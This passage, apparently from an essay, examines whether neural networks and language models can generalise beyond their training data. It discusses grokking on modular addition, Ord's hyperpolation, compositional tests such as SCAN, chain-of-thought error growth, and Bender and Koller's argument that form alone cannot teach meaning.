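Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113, and it eventually got nearly all the others right. Its procedure for adding a and b was roughly this:

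1. Place each number on a circle, with a at the angle 2πka/113, and record the cosine and sine of the angle. Here k is a whole number.
2. Combine the two positions with the formula cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and its counterpart for sines. This gives the position of a + b.
3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is 1 for the correct answer and lower for all others.
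4. Add up the scores for several values of k and choose the answer with the highest total.

Adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same place on the circle, so the sum wraps around without a separate step. But a single circle separates the answers poorly, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains. With one value of k, the closest wrong answer scores 0.998, while the correct answer scores 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For k = 14, the wrong answers closest on the circle differ from the correct one by 8. If all five values count equally, those answers total about 1.4, while the correct answer totals 5.

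The researchers checked this account by altering the network. Its loss fell by 70% when they kept only the components of its output that belonged to the five values of k. When they removed the directions that carried those values, it did worse than uniform guessing.

Earlier in training, the same network had fitted the same sums by memorising them. The memorised solution and the trigonometric one agree on the training data but differ on the other 70% of the table, so the training data alone did not determine which one the network learned. Weight decay favoured the trigonometric solution, which needs smaller weights, and Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without weight decay or a similar pressure. Power and colleagues' division network generalised without it, but took about a million steps.

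Some rules are much harder for these networks to find. Power and colleagues' transformers never generalised on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 in the training time allowed, even when trained on 95% of the table. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny transformer to compute a·b + c·d modulo 10. None of ten runs succeeded with about 8% of the possible cases, but with 40% the model learned the task almost perfectly. When success was defined as 70% accuracy, changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order of rounding, reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 paired runs. The successful models did not show the textbook circle either.

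### Whether completing the table is interpolation

Nanda and colleagues' network received each pair of numbers as a list of zeros and ones, with a one marking each number. Under the convex-hull definition that Balestriero and colleagues used, every unseen pair is therefore an extrapolation, as is every new sentence when sentences are represented by yes-or-no features. If we instead plot the pairs on a 113-by-113 grid, nearly all the unseen ones lie inside the hull of the training pairs, which makes them interpolations. But closeness on the grid is a poor guide to the answer, since (56, 56) gives 112 and its neighbour (56, 57) gives 0.

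The answer changes again in the coordinates that the network learned. After the second step of the procedure, two pairs with the same sum are at the same point on every circle. Each sum has 113 pairs, about 34 of them in the training data, so in an ideal version of the algorithm an unseen pair is at exactly the same point as some training pairs, with no gap to interpolate across.

The unseen pairs are also in distribution, because they come from the same table as the training pairs. The network is in the interpolation regime, since it fits its training data almost perfectly, but it was already in that regime when it was failing on the rest of the table.

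A fair objection is that the network only completed a finite table, and that every number in the table had appeared in training. This objection doesn't apply to the test in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*. Huang and Li (2025) trained two-layer networks on modular sums of 2 to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811 numbers. The input recorded how often each number occurred, so the long sums were far outside the convex hull of the training inputs. Given enough data, networks with sine activations stayed almost perfect, while ReLU networks fell to chance.

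Huang and Li also proved that two sine units, with adjustable offsets, are enough to compute sums of every length. No ReLU network of the kind they studied is exactly right at two different lengths unless the lengths differ by a multiple of the modulus. The sine networks extrapolated correctly because their bias matched the task, since s

ine functions and modular addition are both periodic. But Huang and Li had chosen sine units because they knew that the task was periodic.

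### Hyperpolation

Ord (2024), in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*, splits off a further kind of prediction. An affine combination of points is a weighted sum whose weights add up to 1 but may be negative. The affine hull is the set of all such combinations. For two points, the convex hull is the segment between them and the affine hull is the whole line through them. Ord's three cases are:

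- Interpolation, where the new point is inside the convex hull.
- Extrapolation, where it is outside the convex hull but inside the affine hull.
- Hyperpolation, where it is outside both.

Marcus's 11111 is a hyperpolation because every affine combination of numbers ending in 0 also ends in 0. An unseen pair in the addition table is usually an extrapolation. For instance, (2, 9) equals (2, 5) − (4, 5) + (4, 9), with weights 1, −1 and 1. Xu and colleagues tested a simple case of hyperpolation. When one input was constant throughout training, ReLU networks extrapolated badly even if the function was linear, because the data contained no information about the slope in that direction.

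Ord gives an example in which data measured along a line suggest values away from it. Suppose scientists measure the curve cos(√(x² + 400)). Since 400 is 20², this is cos(√(x² + y²)) with y fixed at 20. The two-variable function is a ripple, like the rings on a pond, whose height depends only on the distance from the centre. The measured curve is a slice through it, and the formula for the whole ripple is simpler than the one for the slice because it doesn't need the constant 400. The ripple formula also predicts heights away from the line. The points (0, 25) and (15, 20) are both 25 units from the centre. The second is on the slice and has a height of about 0.99, so the ripple has the same height at (0, 25).

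Other surfaces fit the same slice. For example, extending the curve unchanged in the new direction gives a height of 0.41 at (0, 25), the same as the curve's height at x = 0. Ord conjectures that the ripple is the best answer, apart from a mirror image centred on the other side of the line. He acknowledges that a definitive answer would need a full theory of mathematical simplicity.

People can hyperpolate, within limits. Lucas, Sterling and Kemp (2012), in *Superspace extrapolation reveals inductive biases in function learning*, showed volunteers two bars and asked them to predict the length of a third. In training, the pairs of lengths fell on a single line in the plane of possible pairs. The volunteers were then tested across the whole plane, without feedback. The third bar's length followed one of five rules, such as the average of the two lengths, their difference or the larger of the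 two. On average, people's predictions resembled the correct function for all five.

The researchers also rotated each problem by a right angle. This leaves the distances between examples unchanged but turns a familiar rule like |x − y| into |x + y − 1|. Average predictions then went wrong for four of the five rules, and the mean error for the difference rule doubled, from 0.123 to 0.247 on a scale from 0 to 1. If people had judged only by similarity to the examples, the rotation should not have mattered. They seem to have drawn on familiar rules, so human hyperpolation also depends on having a bias that fits the problem. Those familiar rules often work well. In *The Human Kernel*, Wilson, Dann and colleagues report that a standard statistical method with its usual settings does poorly on extrapolations that people find trivial.

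Some AI systems hyperpolate well too. A photograph shows a scene at a single moment, so predicting the next few seconds from it is a hyperpolation in time. Image-to-video models do this competently because their developers trained them on many films, pairing each first frame with what followed. Ord's explanation is that these models learn *to generalise*, whereas most systems learn *a generalisation*. The new film is a hyperpolation from the photograph, but it may be an ordinary interpolation among the training films. The commenter who invoked universal approximation made a better argument along these lines, that pretraining can teach a network good expectations about which patterns are likely. A language model could then extend a new pattern in its prompt using expectations learned from many other patterns.

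In 2024, Ord tentatively suggested that weak hyperpolation was limiting the creativity of generative AI, citing the apparent lack of new results in mathematics or science from such models. That lack ended with the discoveries of 2026. The suggestion also depends on the choice of coordinates. Ord observes that Darwin's theory could be explained using only words from the King James Bible, so a new idea can be expressed in old vocabulary. He describes how biological evolution also makes new things from familiar parts. Mutations rearrange the same DNA letters, some of the results are unlike any earlier organism, and the environment tests them. A model that writes programs in familiar symbols and learns from a checker's results is in a comparable position.

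### The biases of large models

Huang and Li's sine networks are functions fitted to examples, and they are reliable far from those examples. The second step of the interpolation argument, that a fitted function is reliable only near its data, is therefore false as a general claim. A defender can narrow it to the claim that large models, as developers now train them, have biases that work only near their data. This narrower claim could be true for some kinds of problem and false for others, and we can't settle it just by showing that the models are fitted functions.

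The narrower claim has some support, because in several of the successes, people who already knew the form of the answer built the right bias into the network. Huang and Li supplied the sines, and Xu and colleagues supplied the minimum. When a problem is unsolved, people may not yet know which bias to build in.

Landgrebe and Smith object more broadly that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that past data cannot capture, so there is no stable function for a network to learn. This objection is serious for predicting what people will do but much weaker in mathematics, where the rules of addition do not change after training.

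Training can also produce a useful bias that nobody designed. Nanda and colleagues' transformer had ReLU units, but it learned its own sines and cosines. Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover this, because it assumes an idealised "kernel regime", in which a network's internal features hardly change. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, proved that in this regime a model that treats all the symbols alike must train on a constant fraction of all possible cases to do well on modular addition. They also found that networks leave the regime after overfitting, and proved that certain two-layer networks outside it can generalise from far fewer cases.

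Networks find different versions of the algorithm depending on their design and training settings, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image generator that also learned to do modular addition using trigonometric identities.

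Those networks were trained for the task, but a general-purpose language model has similar structure. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studied Llama using probes, small models that read information from a larger model's internal activity. The probes were trained on sums of two numbers between 1 and 199, and they found wave-like patterns that varied with the sum. Without retraining, the same probes found similar patterns while Llama worked on problems about hours, months and weekdays. Llama therefore seems to reuse structure from ordinary addition in these problems, though this does not show that it would add correctly far beyond the range tested.

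## New combinations of familiar steps in language models

Convex hulls are little use for sequences of words, because word-by-word coordinates put every new sentence outside the hull and researchers have not agreed on better coordinates. Researchers therefore usually test how far a language model can go beyond its training data by training it on the parts of a task and holding back certain combinations, lengths or depths of reasoning. A model that solves the held-back cases shows compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of parts that were each in the training data. Holding cases back also defines what counts as new before the model answers.

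### Following new commands

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced a test of this kind called SCAN. It has 20,910 commands in a tiny artificial version of English, each paired with the actions that carry it out. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

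When the researchers trained networks on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on 4% of the commands was enough to get about 93% right. The results were much worse when the held-back commands differed systematically from the others. After training on commands that needed at most 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the longer ones right. In another test, the training commands included every use of "walk", "run" and "look", but "jump" only on its own. The best network was right on 1.2% of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

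"Jump twice" is an interpolation by Gary Marcus's "training space" standard, because the training data include "jump" as a first word and "twice" as a second. The networks' learned coordinates explain the failure better. Lake and Baroni compared one network's internal vectors for different commands, using a similarity scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, but the closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The vector for "jump" was not close to those for the other verbs, so what the network had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump twice". A person who knows what "twice" means would need no examples of "jump" in combination. Adding 8 combined "jump" commands to the network's training data raised its accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%.

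Six years later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, nearly solved the "jump" test with a small standard transformer by changing the training instead of the network. Each training episode contained some example commands with their actions, then a new command for the network to carry out. The meanings of the words changed from episode to episode, so the network could not memorise what "jump" meant and had to infer it from the examples. Its error rate on the "jump" test was 0.22%, against 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training.

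The researchers also gave 25 people a similar task with invented words. Of the people's answers, 80.7% followed the rules exactly, compared with 82.4% of the network's. But the same training did not help with SCAN's length test, where the network got every command wrong. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the particular commands are new. This again illustrates Toby Ord's distinction between learning a generalisation and learning to generalise, because the network had been trained to handle new words but not to produce longer sequences.

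### Multiplying large numbers

Long multiplication is a natural test for larger models because it combines a few simple operations many times. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time. They then trained the older GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems of limited size. It became nearly perfect on new problems of those sizes but failed on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions didn't help with the larger problems, and neither did training it far beyond the point where its accuracy levelled off, although small transformers had learned modular arithmetic through such prolonged training.

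The models' partly correct answers suggested what method they were using. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so 347 × 682 must end in 4 because 7 × 2 is 14. The first digits roughly indicate the product's size. Dziri and colleagues found that their models had learned such links without learning to multiply. They concluded that the models mostly matched pieces of the calculation to pieces seen in training, and that transformers might be inherently limited on problems with many steps.

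Models have since improved, but working without written steps is still a handicap. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that most models now get more than 90% of three-digit multiplications right when they have to answer at once, but that even the leading models can't do five-digit ones this way. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) shows that the training method also matters. On four-digit problems, a model trained only on questions and answers fails, while one trained with written steps that are gradually removed learns to multiply correctly without writing anything down. So a transformer can represent the procedure but has difficulty learning it from answers alone.

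### Familiar steps in an unfamiliar chain

Writing out intermediate steps before answering is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) has a small example of what it can do. Suppose a model has trained only on products of single digits, multiplications by 10, and additions. It has never seen a one-digit number multiplied by a two-digit one. Asked for 7 × 26, it can write:

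1. 7 × 2 = 14
2. 14 × 10 = 140
3. 7 × 6 = 42
4. 140 + 42 = 182

Each line is a kind of problem found in the training data, but the question as a whole is not. Whether the answer is an interpolation or an extrapolation therefore depends on whether we consider the individual steps or the whole task.

This is a problem for the interpolation argument. Even if a system were reliable only near its examples, a chain of reliable steps could lead it to an answer that is not near any of them. The argument works only if such chains break down. They might if the model chose the wrong next step or if the steps became less reliable in a longer chain. In this example, a fixed rule for splitting the problem determines the next step.

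Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, argue that chains of reasoning do break down. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew what the training data contained. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string. Training covered three of the four possible pairs, leaving out the one that moves the first letter to the end twice. The models got 100% of new strings right for the familiar pairs and 0.01% for the missing pair, where they wrote the intermediate reasoning correctly but then gave the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the models imitating the most similar pair from training. Models trained on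 strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

These failures are striking, but little in the training data required the models to treat the two operations as separate. There were only three pairs, and a model that memorised each pair as a unit would have had a perfect score in training. The models quickly learned the missing pair in further training when it made up about 0.015% of the data. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they further trained two existing models, of 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the same puzzles. They acknowledge that it is hard to measure how far real questions are from a commercial model's training data, because the data are secret.

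They also prove that a model's average error on new problems is at most its training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. This is an upper bound, so it does not imply that the error will be large. When test problems never occur in training, as with the missing pair, the bound is higher than the largest possible error and therefore does not limit it.

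Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) got much better results on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They further trained the language model Qwen3-4B on five operations on strings of six symbols, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates. At each step, the model wrote the current string and the remaining operations. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved.

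| Training data | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 92 | 63 | 36 | 22 |
| Three-step chains | 99 | 96 | 89 | 79 |
| Three-step problems, answers only | 76 | 30 | 11 | 5 |

The model in the second row was trained on chains of at most three steps, yet it solved 79% of the nine-step problems. In a version of SCAN's "jump" test, the researchers left one operation out of every multi-step training example and showed it only on its own. The model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step problems, depending on which operation was left out.

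The two studies differ in several ways, so we can't be sure which difference matters. Liang and colleagues' model was trained on more operations in more combinations, and it kept an explicit record of what remained to be done. Without this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

Models do not always need to write out their steps to solve problems slightly longer than those in training. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) describes a small model that did arithmetic problems without written steps. It got 99% right with one more step than in training and nearly 90% with two more, although the paper attributes this kind of reasoning to shortcuts.

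### How errors grow

If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that every step in a 100-step chain is right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.004%. Dziri and colleagues gave a theoretical argument of this kind for expecting transformers to fail on long problems.

Liang and colleagues prove more generally that the error on the whole task is at most a constant times the sum of the errors on the steps. The constant depends on how much text each step contains but not on the number of steps. They also show that the sum is unavoidable in some tasks, where every mistake reaches the final answer. With a fixed number of training examples per step, the part of the error that comes from limited data grows more slowly, with the square root of the chain's length, because the same predictor handles every step and learns from all the examples. Making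 the chain four times as long therefore doubles this part of the error.

Their experiments also show that assuming a constant error rate per step can overestimate accuracy on long chains. The model trained on single steps solved 92% of the three-step problems, which corresponds to about 97% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have solved 77% of the nine-step problems, but it solved 22%. The same calculation predicts 98% for the model trained on three-step chains, but it solved 79%. A step late in a long chain was evidently harder than the same kind of step in a short one. Some of the added difficulty may be due to changes in the strings, since one operation duplicates symbols. But a late step also comes after more text than the model had seen before a step in training. The theory allows for this with an extra term for any mismatch between the steps in training and the steps in the target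 task.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that extra text directly in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Their models evaluated nested expressions, keeping only the last digit at each stage. In one example, the model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 6 (the last digit of 16), and adds 1 to get 7. The researchers trained two copies of the same six-layer transformer on the same calculations. One kept all its earlier steps in its context, as usual. The other was recursive, meaning that it opened a fresh context for each subproblem and passed only the answer back.

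Both models were nearly perfect on calculations as long as those in training. On calculations 25% to 50% longer, the ordinary model's accuracy fell to 24.5%, while the recursive model's was 99.3%. At two to two and a half times the training length, the recursive model's accuracy was 98.6%, while the ordinary model's was 10.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing a digit at random.

To find out what the ordinary model had learned, Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, a value from deep inside the calculation always equalled the final answer, so a model could copy it. On test problems where this was no longer true, the ordinary model still gave the copied value 92.7% of the time and got 7% of the answers right. The recursive model had no access to that value when it produced the final answer, and it got 87.3% right.

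The ordinary model could have represented the correct rule, and the researchers prove that a transformer with access to the whole text can imitate a recursive one with little overhead. The ordinary model learned the shortcut instead because it is biased towards simple rules and the shortcut was simpler. The failures therefore show how ordinary training can teach a step in a form that depends on its context, but they don't show that chain-of-thought reasoning can never extend to longer problems.

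Isolation also has limits. The recursive model's accuracy fell to 76.4% on calculations more than five times the training length, partly because some subproblems were longer than any in training. The training data also showed the model exactly how to divide each calculation, which is guidance that someone working on an unsolved problem usually doesn't have.

### Depth and breadth

Going beyond the training data can mean using longer chains of reasoning or applying the same reasoning to an unfamiliar subject. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, call the first depth and the second breadth. They studied both by using small models of 100 million parameters and artificial word problems, which let them control everything the models saw. One problem might ask for the number of animals in a zoo, and another with the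 same arithmetic might be about teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if the steps were also right.

To test depth, they pretrained a model on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then applied reinforcement learning using problems of different difficulty. Their main measure was pass@128, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more reliable but did not raise pass@128, since the model could already solve those problems with enough tries. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve, did raise pass@128, including on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the model had scored close to zero. The largest gain from well-chosen problems was 42 percentage points. Practice on problems that were already familiar brought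 little or no such gain. The same was true of problems that were much too hard, since there is no success to reward if every attempt fails.

To test breadth, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data came from an unfamiliar setting, including only that setting's simplest problems, which took two operations. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, drawing half of the problems from that setting. When the setting had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model still failed to transfer its skills there. At 1%, it generalised well, even to problems with 20 operations. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's reasoning in a new setting only if the model already had a minimal grasp of that setting's basic problems.

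Adding a stage called mid-training between pretraining and reinforcement learning also helped. Mid-training uses the same next-token prediction as pretraining but concentrates on problems near the limit of the model's ability. With the same total compute, adding it improved results on the hardest problems by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

In these experiments, whether reinforcement learning took models beyond their training data depended on the conditions. It did so for depth when the practice problems were slightly too hard, and for breadth only after some exposure. But the models were tiny and all the problems were arithmetic, so we shouldn't expect the 1% threshold to hold for a large language model.

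Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, found that reasoning can transfer to very different material. They trained models with 8 billion parameters on abstract puzzles, such as finding truth values that satisfy a logical formula, using solutions written by larger models. They then tested the trained models on tasks in ordinary language, including detective stories and claims from Twitter and Wikipedia. The largest gain was 14.6 percentage points. This doesn't conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, because the test material was new only relative to the puzzles, and the models had already seen a great deal of ordinary language in pretraining.

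### Checking and retrying

The 37% chance of getting a chain of 100 steps right applies when the model makes one attempt and never corrects a mistake. If it makes five independent attempts at the whole chain, the chance that at least one is right rises to about 90%. This helps only if the model or its user can recognise a correct attempt, for example by running a program against its tests.

Checking each step is far more efficient. Suppose a checker catches every mistake and the model gets one second try at any step it failed. The chance of failing the same step twice is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so all 100 steps succeed about 99% of the time. Even 1,000 steps succeed about 90% of the time, whereas a model that repeated the whole chain would need more than 20,000 attempts on average. If the checker catches only nine in ten mistakes but never rejects a correct step, and the model can retry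 until a step passes, a 100-step chain still succeeds about 90% of the time.

These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but a model that has learned the wrong rule may make the same mistake every time. For example, Yang and colleagues' ordinary model would probably keep copying the planted value. Zhang and colleagues' pretrained model scored near zero on problems with 15 to 20 operations, even with 128 attempts at each. A model that solves a problem on 1% of its attempts will succeed at least once in 128 independent attempts about 72% of the time, so this model's chance per attempt was far below 1% on nearly all of these problems. More attempts would have helped little, but training on somewhat easier problems worked.

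While a model is in use, a checker can select the correct steps that the model already produces occasionally, and during training its results can change which steps the model is likely to produce. Liang and colleagues' theory leaves out reinforcement learning and search during use, so its account of how errors accumulate does not apply directly to systems that rely on them.

### Howard's claim about recombination

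Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher who helped develop an early method of pretraining language models in 2018, made a strong version of the interpolation argument in a podcast interview released in March 2026. He said that models are very good at combining things people have already worked out, and that the training data are so vast that nobody knows how far this can go. But he denied that models can move outside the training distribution with any success. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, which Anthropic's Claude had written in Rust. Howard regarded it as an interpolation between existing compilers and Rust code, and pointed out that it shared an odd design choice with a well-known compiler. He also said that in his own research, models often switch abruptly from giving clever answers to giving foolish ones, which he took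 as a sign that his work had moved outside their training data.

Howard's claim allows for recombination, so Liang and colleagues' nine-step chains do not refute it. His experience also resembles the results of some experiments. Yang and colleagues' ordinary model fell from nearly perfect to almost random accuracy over a modest increase in length, and a user who didn't know the training lengths would have seen a similarly sudden collapse. But Howard's general reason, that fitted curves become inaccurate beyond their data, is too broad. The sine networks for modular addition showed that whether this happens depends on the system's inductive bias.

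Critics reply that nobody can diagnose these failures without knowing what is in the corpus. Suppose a model gives a foolish answer about how objects fit together in a room. It may have failed to extrapolate because the corpus contained nothing like the question, or failed to interpolate because it learned too little from a few similar cases. The network might also be badly suited to spatial problems, or the user might have left out something important. Concluding from the failure that the question must have been outside the distribution assumes what Howard needs to show.

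The claim also needs a limit on what counts as recombination. If any abstract blend of existing ideas is inside the distribution, then so are proofs that use known methods in a new order and much of what human researchers produce. A narrower definition would make the claim easier to test, but it might place the compiler outside the distribution, which would be evidence against the claim.

When the training corpus is known, researchers can check whether a model has seen the material before, but they still have to decide whether to compare subproblems or whole texts. Yang and colleagues prove that a model with access to the whole text can solve a subproblem correctly within a training example and still fail when the same subproblem appears alone. This is a failure on familiar material if the unit is the subproblem, but a failure to extrapolate if the unit is the whole text given to the model.

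## The argument that form alone cannot teach meaning

The stronger version of the meaning argument comes from Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which argues that training on form alone cannot teach meaning. The paper defines form as anything observable about language, such as ink on a page, the bytes in a file or the movements of a speaker's mouth.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents. A communicative intent is what a speaker is trying to get across, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a particular window open. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intent that people can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Their argument has three premises:

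1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which concern things outside language.
2. A language model, defined as a system trained only to predict strings, receives only expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to recover their relation to anything outside language.
4. So a language model has no way to learn meaning.

They illustrate the third premise with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

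Small talk goes well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may accept this reply, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks. A asks how to make a weapon out of them, and the octopus has no useful answer.

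### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese texts and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese, but by matching shapes according to the rules he produces answers that pass for a native speaker's. He still understands none of the Chinese, so he concluded that a computer running the same program understands none of it either. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and would still not understand Chinese. His answer assumes that a system inside him could not understand something that he doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a counterexample by Cole, in which each of a person's neurons is conscious and thinks only in Chinese,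 while the person they make up understands only English.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad imagined learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. He thought this would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way. He thought it would be impossible for someone with no first language. He proposed connecting basic symbols such as "horse" to sensory input, using a neural network that learns to recognise horses, and building the other symbols from the basic ones.

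The three arguments differ in what they are about and what would answer them. Searle's argument is about running a program, so extra data would not answer it. *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts that when critics suggested putting the computer in a robot that walks around a Beijing market, Searle replied that the computer would still be in the position of the man in the room. *The Vector Grounding Problem* points out that Searle's criticism also covers neural networks, while Harnad's covers only systems that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Bender and Koller's argument is about training data, so the right additional data could answer it.

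Bender and Koller also disagree with Searle about behaviour. The answers from his room are perfect, but their octopus eventually gives an answer that reveals it does not understand. Unlike Searle's argument, theirs therefore implies that a system trained only on form will fail a sensitive enough test.

### What a learner can get from assertions

Bender and Koller made the same argument about programming. They imagined a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, but never shown any program's inputs and outputs. They argued that the model could not run a program, because the code does not contain information about how to execute it. Colleagues objected that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code produces the expected result. Bender and Koller accepted that the model could get partial grounding from these tests if its developers equipped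 it to interpret them.

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out mathematically how much such tests could teach. Their learner can ask an oracle whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it must turn each expression into a representation. A second procedure, without access to the oracle, must then tell from two representations whether the expressions have the same value in any given context. If this works for every expression, the learner "emulates" the meaning of the language.

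Merrill and colleagues proved that this is always possible if an expression has the same value wherever it occurs. Take a language of sums such as 2+6. The learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order, starting with 0, 1, 2, and queries whether each one equals 2+6. It gets its first "yes" at 8 and stores that string's position in the list. It stores the same position for 5+3 and a different one for 4+5, so it can tell which sums are equal by comparing positions. Because values do not depend on context, these equalities also hold inside longer sums, such as 2+6+4 and 5+3+4.

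This learner has grouped expressions that have equal values, but it has not learned that 8 is the number of legs a spider has. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that if meaning consists in referring to things in the world, an ungrounded system does not have it.

They also proved that emulation is not always possible when values depend on context. In their example, M is a secret number that may be infinite. Each program sets a number n and defines an expression, leq(), that is true if n is less than M, so the value of leq() can depend on the program. Suppose the learner has asked whether leq() equals "True" for values of n up to 1,000, and the answer was yes every time. The learner would form the same representations whether M is infinite or 1,001. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the representations must give a wrong answer in one of these cases.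 The same problem arises at a larger n if the learner asks about larger numbers.

This result is narrow. If M were guaranteed to be finite, the learner could find it by trying n = 0, 1, 2 and so on until leq() became false. If n only went up to a million, the learner could find what it needed in about 20 questions by halving the range each time. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, and their definition of emulation allows no errors, a standard people don't meet either.

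The difficulty also arises outside text. Someone who ran these programs and watched the results would learn whether n was less than M for the values they tried, which is what the oracle reveals, so they would face the same difficulty. The theorem describes another case of underdetermination, as when many curves pass through the same three points.

Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained small networks on pairs of logical formulas with the same value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F), where both sides are false. Neither T nor F ever stood alone on one side, so no training example directly stated that a formula was true or false. The researchers then used a probe to predict from a model's internal vectors whether two new formulas had the same value. With a model like GPT-2, the probe was right 98.8% of the time, compared with about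 50% for an untrained model. Learning was harder but still possible when the researchers changed the language so that the surrounding formula could reverse an expression's value, and the probe's accuracy fell to 79.9%.

The results depended heavily on the data and the model, though. Accuracy was at chance unless the training data included trivial lines of the form a = a, presumably because these ruled out readings in which "=" links opposites. A second type of model, trained to fill in gaps, stayed at chance with the same probe even in the easier language.

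### Whether text is only form

The second premise of Bender and Koller's argument uses "form" to mean observable marks. The third premise adds that these marks carry too little information about the world, which does not follow from their being marks. An unlabelled column of hourly readings from a tide gauge contains only numerals, but anyone who analysed it would find a cycle of about 12 hours and 25 minutes, because the tides follow that cycle.

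Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that text is similar. Things and events shape what people do, which shapes how they write, and their writing shapes a model's parameters. Rhee calls the result a referential profile, the whole pattern of descriptions, perceptions, inferences, uses and corrections through which an expression comes to pick something out. "Paris" has one profile in texts about France and another in texts about Texas. Human profiles also draw on perception and memory. A model can inherit only the part that leaves traces in language, so Rhee claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference. Rhee also observes that nobody can inspect the link between a word and a thing in another person's mind, so we judge what others refer to by how they use words, draw distinctions and accept corrections.

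Bender and Koller partly agree, since they say that what the octopus learns is a reflection of the islanders' intents. The disagreement is about whether such a reflection can be enough. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives a reason to think it can't. It describes a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, and whose texts have the same statistics. A model trained on those texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours.

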